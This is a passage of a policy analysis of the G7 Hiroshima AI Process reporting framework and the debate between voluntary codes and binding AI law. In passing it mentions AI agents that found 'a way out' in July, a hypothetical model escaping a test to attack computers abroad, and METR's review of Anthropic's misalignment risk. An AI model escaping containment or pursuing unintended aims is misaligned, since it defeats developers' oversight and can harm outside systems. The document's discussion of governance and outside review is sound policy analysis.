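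Bogen and colleagues also want governments and large customers to consider giving weight to a good report when they award contracts or funding. That would make reporting more valuable to companies, but also give them a stronger reason to write flattering reports. The advice on audits matters more if this incentive is to improve companies' practices as well as their reports.

Brookings has ties to some of the companies it assessed. It discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, are general, unrestricted donors, and states that donations did not influence the findings. Joshua Meltzer, one of the authors, left Brookings before publication and now works on AI policy at Amazon Web Services. Amanda Craig, the Microsoft director from the OECD's press release, gave feedback on the study. The study's overall verdict on the framework is favourable, as these ties might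 lead one to expect. Its criticism of large developers is more credible because it goes against the donors' interests.

### Should anyone rank the reports?

The best account of why companies take part comes from a University of Tokyo team. In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke anonymously and for themselves. All 11 companies were large; seven were Japanese and four American. The team could not arrange interviews with the other eight organisations, which included Anthropic and every participant with fewer than 250 employees.

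The interviewees had five audiences in mind: international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, national policymakers, business customers and technical partners, the general public, and their own staff. A report for a customer's engineers needs technical detail that would put off the public. These differences in audience explain some of the variation that Bogen and colleagues later found, and they mean that a short, plain report is not necessarily evasive.

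Many interviewees valued preparing the report as much as the published document. To answer the questions, they had to coordinate across departments and clarify who was responsible for what. Some companies mostly rearranged material they had already published, while several Japanese firms struggled to explain the exercise to colleagues. The benefit is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people who had just done the work and had some reason to think it worthwhile. Bogen and colleagues asked in their survey whether completing the form had encouraged changes to company policy. They report internal benefits in general terms but don't say how many respondents gave each answer.

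In June 2025 Ema and colleagues presented their findings at a closed meeting in Tokyo, along with a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly because they feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part, and the researchers largely came to agree. The researchers wrote that readers should treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to mechanisms outside the Hiroshima process. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The OECD later reported the same objection from participants, who warned that a ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation".

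There is a good argument against ranking the reports. If an evaluator marks companies down for admitting that they don't watermark their content, their next reports will be vaguer about it. A company that files nothing gets no score, so a ranking could embarrass a firm that had tried to be open while leaving Meta, which filed no report, looking no worse than before.

However, the objections came from a meeting that most of the interviewed companies attended, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official whom Ema and colleagues call a driving force behind the process, opened the meeting. Tokyo College's *What is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework?* (2025) also lists the ministry, the OECD and three reporting companies on the programme for the team's public presentation of its work in July. The team had good access to the people who run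 the scheme, but perhaps less independence from them than an outside evaluator would want.

Bogen and colleagues point out that vagueness can also deter participation. A company with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers can't distinguish it from a weak one, and small firms spend time working out what an open question requires. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps. They accept that requiring too much detail could drive smaller firms away, which is one reason they propose different guidance for different kinds of organisation.

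Outsiders already compare the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, does so in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index credits OpenAI with strong external testing and urges it to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisory group. It praises Anthropic's evaluations and calls on the company to restore its weakened commitments on pausing development. Outsiders judge these companies whether or not the Hiroshima reports include scores, so leaving scores out mainly makes the reports less relevant to those judgements.

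Most of Bogen and colleagues' recommendations would not require a ranking. If two suppliers answered the same question about incident response, a customer could compare their answers without anyone publishing a ranking.

### What version 2.0 has added

The new form addresses several of these criticisms. Its role-specific questions and tick-boxes should make reports easier to compare, and its simpler layout should help small firms. The OECD has done less to help readers find comparable reports. Bogen and colleagues wanted readers to be able to filter by type and size of organisation and by question, whereas the OECD's website lets them search by keyword, country and reporting period.

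The OECD still does not verify the substance of reports. A tick-box may make this problem slightly worse if a company can claim a practice with one click, although readers can question what the company writes in the free text beside it.

Version 2.0 is also a rough test of the claim that a stricter format drives companies away. The number of reports rose from 25 to 35, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all returned. This suggests that companies will tolerate a moderate amount of structure, but not that they like it, because the OECD simplified the form at the same time and recruited heavily around the French launch. The increase also doesn't show how companies would respond to rankings, which nobody has introduced.

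The OECD's first findings from the new form cover the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. They are more precise than those of the previous year, especially on AI agents. In *Governing agentic AI*, the OECD counts 26 organisations that build or deploy agents, for purposes that range from internal research to customer service and healthcare. Of those 26:

- 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents
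- 16 described how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime
- 8 described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory available to the agent and the other systems it connects to

The last figure is the most worrying, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. An assessment of the model alone could easily have missed the way out that OpenAI's agents found in July. Even very small companies seem able to assess access. One firm with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks what each of its AI tools can connect to and how far the tool could act on its own.

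These numbers are based on what organisations chose to report. Some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without mentioning it, and some of the eight may do so less thoroughly than they suggest. The numbers also can't show a trend from 2025, because the questions are new and so are about half of the 31 organisations.

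## Is a voluntary code enough, or is binding law needed?

The best argument for the Hiroshima process's Code of Conduct is that it may influence what customers, judges and legislators do, even though no court can enforce it. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University made this argument in their 2024 report for CSIS and updated it in a 2025 journal article, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. If they are right, counting company reports, the most visible product of the process, misses much of the code's effect.

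### How a voluntary code could gain legal weight

A voluntary code can become enforceable through private contracts. A hospital that buys an AI system could, for example, require the supplier to follow the Code, and a court could then enforce that requirement. If someone sues a developer for negligence, a court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and it could use the Code, which the whole G7 has endorsed, as a guide. Companies may also follow the Code early because they expect later regulation to resemble it.

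Habuka and Socol de la Osa focus mainly on legislation. Lawmakers could refer to the Code by name, incorporate it formally, or write rules with the same content. If every G7 member did so, much of the work a company did for one regulator would also count with the others, even under separate national laws. On this view, the Code is a shared first draft for binding rules rather than an alternative to them.

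The claims about contracts and negligence are the least developed part of the argument. The two scholars support them with general research on soft law and give no example of a contract or judgment that relies on the Code. The Code's wording would also cause trouble in court, because a claimant who complains that a developer failed to share information "as appropriate" would still have to prove what was appropriate.

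They largely accept this criticism themselves, writing that the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". In CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper funded by the Japanese government, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson more bluntly called the 11 principles "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without further detail. Allen and Adamson were wrong about subscribing, since dozens of organisations have since reported under the Code, and the vagueness probably made it easier for them to do so.

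The opposite view, that the Code is more specific than most AI principles, also has some merit. Habuka and Socol de la Osa themselves group it with the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, as an attempt to turn values into practical guidance. An instruction to protect model weights, or to test whether a model can help with chemical weapons, is quite concrete compared with a general call for fairness and safety. But developers also need to know how much testing is enough, which the G7 did not specify.

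For a fuller version of the Code, the two scholars propose:

- a glossary, and criteria such as computing effort for deciding which systems count as advanced
- a list of typical risks, with a separate category for the systems that could do the most widespread harm
- standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents
- certification of high-risk systems, and repeated audits
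- ways for injured people to obtain redress, possibly with a lighter burden of proof
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI

The OECD's questionnaire provides a common format for reports, and version 2.0 covers deployers more clearly, which the scholars also wanted. The G7 has not revised the Code itself, which still lacks the definitions, risk categories, certification and audits the scholars wanted.

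### What became of the routes into law

Habuka and Socol de la Osa identified a possible route for the Code into law or official guidance in the EU as a whole and in each G7 country outside it. They presented these routes as opportunities and did not predict that governments would take them. What governments have done since is still a fair test of the Code's influence.

| Jurisdiction | Possible route | What happened by December 2026 | Use of the Hiroshima texts |
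|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill that could make the principles enforceable | The bill lapsed in January 2025 | None through AIDA |
| EU | Codes of practice under the AI Act | The EU produced its own Code of Practice | Lawmakers reported some influence on the Act |
| Japan | A proposed law on advanced models | Parliament passed a law without new penalties | The government put the principles into voluntary guidelines |
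| United Kingdom | Updated guidance on frontier AI and possible regulation | The government promised binding rules that build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments | No clear use |
| United States | Federal bills on AI risk and guidance from NIST | President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and officials turned to control over releases | Officials reported some help with the revoked order |

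Japan is the clearest case of a country copying the Hiroshima texts into its own policy. In April 2024, its government put the Guiding Principles directly into its voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*. Two months earlier, a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had proposed much stricter rules for developers of advanced models, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and duties to report to the government. According to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, the law that parliament passed in May 2025 contains no new regulations or penalties. It does provide for guidelines in line with international norms, which gives the Hiroshima texts some support in statute. Still, Japan launched the process and did not make the Code binding, so it is hard to see why other countries would.

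The Code may have had more influence in Europe, though the evidence is thin. Members of the European Parliament told Allen and Adamson that the Code had directly inspired parts of the AI Act. The Parliament had proposed rules for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the G7 published the Code, so any influence must have come late in the negotiations.

The same lawmakers supported a more ambitious plan, under which a company that followed the Code would enjoy a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's codes of practice for general-purpose models if the G7 developed the Code far enough. Regulators would assume that the company was complying unless they had evidence otherwise. This would have given developers a strong legal reason to follow the Hiroshima Code. Allen and Adamson calculated that the G7 had about 11 months, until February 2025, to add the necessary detail. The G7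 spent much of that time on the reporting questionnaire, and the EU attached legal benefits to its own Code of Practice instead. CeSIA later found that the Hiroshima questions overlapped with EU rules, but this doesn't show that either side copied the other, since both may reflect what leading companies were already doing.

Elsewhere, the routes from the Code to binding law mostly closed for reasons unrelated to the Code. Canada's parliamentary session ended before members passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). In the United States, the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 did not come from the Hiroshima process, and the incident reporting rules in state laws do not appear to either.

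None of the five has made compliance with the Code a legal duty, and shared legislation has not produced interoperability. The Code may have had more effect through contracts, but companies rarely publish them.

### Why critics want binding rules

The Code's most obvious weakness is that a company can ignore it with little consequence, since the only sanction is removal from a list the company chose to join. Also, no one in the process checks whether a company's report is true.

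An outside check can add a lot to a company's own risk assessment. In October 2026 METR, one of the independent groups that OpenAI named in its Hiroshima report, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models still had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

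This is a better argument for outside checks than for legislation. Government institutes already test some models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, and the G7 could encourage similar reviews of company reports without legislation. A law would matter most for developers that refuse to cooperate. Meta and xAI have not filed a Hiroshima report, so they seem unlikely to volunteer for a more demanding review under the same scheme.

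Soft law also works better on some organisations than others. *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes it as a way to reduce unintentional risks, especially at large companies. Small firms often don't hear about guidelines, and malicious actors ignore them. The paper suggests that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of their relationship with government. Their acceptance is a weak basis for a code also meant to cover companies in California.

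### Political support in 2025 and 2026

A voluntary process also depends on governments continuing to ask companies to take part. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" that dealt mainly with growth and adoption. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) of the research institute RAND Europe pointed out that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions. They saw this as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation and competition. They also cited the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes and the EU's withdrawal of a proposed law on liability for AI.

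Shamir and Khullar called for joint research on dangerous capabilities, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and coordinated company disclosure that builds on the Code, but not for a binding G7 regime. They complained that the G7 had neglected even the voluntary work that should have been easy to agree on.

The record for 2026 is more mixed. In a May declaration, the G7 digital ministers commended the revised Reporting Framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent (G7, 2026). They did not mention the Code of Conduct and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to risks.

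The leaders met in Evian, France, three weeks later. Euronews (2026) reported that AI was a major topic and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to examine the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. The statement doesn't mention the Hiroshima process. According to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), the leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models.

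Much of the discussion was about access. Days earlier, the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter, who writes for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, argues that this made the other members more anxious about their dependence on the United States. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. A government that wants this access has a reason not to press American companies too hard on safety, but it also has a stronger interest in knowing how those companies manage risk.

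By autumn, safety was again prominent. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to foreign counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 20 October the G7 digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models. The Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the French chair's statement. The ministers discussed misuse, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and steps developers can take before and after release. They saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents, and considered a dedicated high-level group but did not decide to create one.

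The chair listed the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, technical standards bodies and a network of government testing institutes among the existing efforts that the G7 could use. Developers' cooperation would still be voluntary. In November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to build safe and secure AI.

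The decline in G7 interest that Shamir and Khullar saw was therefore temporary. But that interest seems to depend on events, and the Hiroshima process has become one of several tools rather than the centre of the G7's work on AI. The G7 also has no permanent staff, as Allen and Adamson note, so the process relies heavily on the OECD. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

### What supporters of soft law can reply

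Supporters of a voluntary code can point first to its speed. The G7 issued the Code about five months after the Hiroshima summit. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Developers therefore had G7 guidance for almost two years before these EU duties applied. The effect of this early start is hard to judge because the first company reports did not appear until spring 2025.

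Voluntary rules are also easier to adapt, as the OECD's new questions about AI agents show. But a binding duty can be combined with guidance that officials update more often. The EU, for example, leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The G7 has also made little use of its freedom to adapt the Code, whose 11 actions have not changed since 2023.

The most convincing reply is the third, that some governments will support a voluntary code but would almost certainly reject a binding agreement. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance strongly criticised the EU's digital and AI rules. Fifteen months later, the same administration joined the other G7 members in commending the Reporting Framework. A treaty is possible, as the Council of Europe adopted one on AI and human rights in 2024, but it binds the states that join rather than companies, which may notice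 little until those states act domestically.

Binding rules also depend on political will, as Canada's lapsed bill and the EU's postponed deadlines show. But once enacted, a law stays in force until someone changes it, whereas a voluntary scheme can decline if governments just stop promoting it.

### Who can take part

Habuka and Socol de la Osa defend the G7's narrow membership on the grounds that its members produced about 26% of world output in 2023 and share democratic values. Bitter describes the G7 as the main forum where advanced economies coordinate with the most powerful AI companies, but thinks the exclusion of China leaves its claim to universal legitimacy in question.

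The democratic argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Governments that disagree about free speech will struggle to write common rules on disinformation. They have less reason to disagree about a model that escapes from a test and attacks computers abroad, and a Chinese model could do that as easily as an American one. China brought in binding measures on generative AI in August 2023, two months before the G7 published the Code.

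The Friends Group was meant to widen participation, and by August 2026 it had grown to 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬. But Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 member countries could not report under version 1 because their governments did not meet the OECD's location requirement. The 13 were Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The position of the three EU members, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, was uncertain because the EU itself adheres to the OECD's AI principles.

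The reporting scheme excludes organisations from some Friends Group countries, which is odd for a process that presents its growing membership as a success. A Kenyan company could not report that it follows the Code, even though Kenya's government could declare its support for it. Excluding the United Arab Emirates matters more, because developers plan to build one of the world's largest AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the scheme to every Friends Group member and offering a lighter form to organisations with few resources. The OECD does not check the substance of any report, so admitting these countries would add little to its work. Version 2.0 nevertheless appears to keep the restriction.
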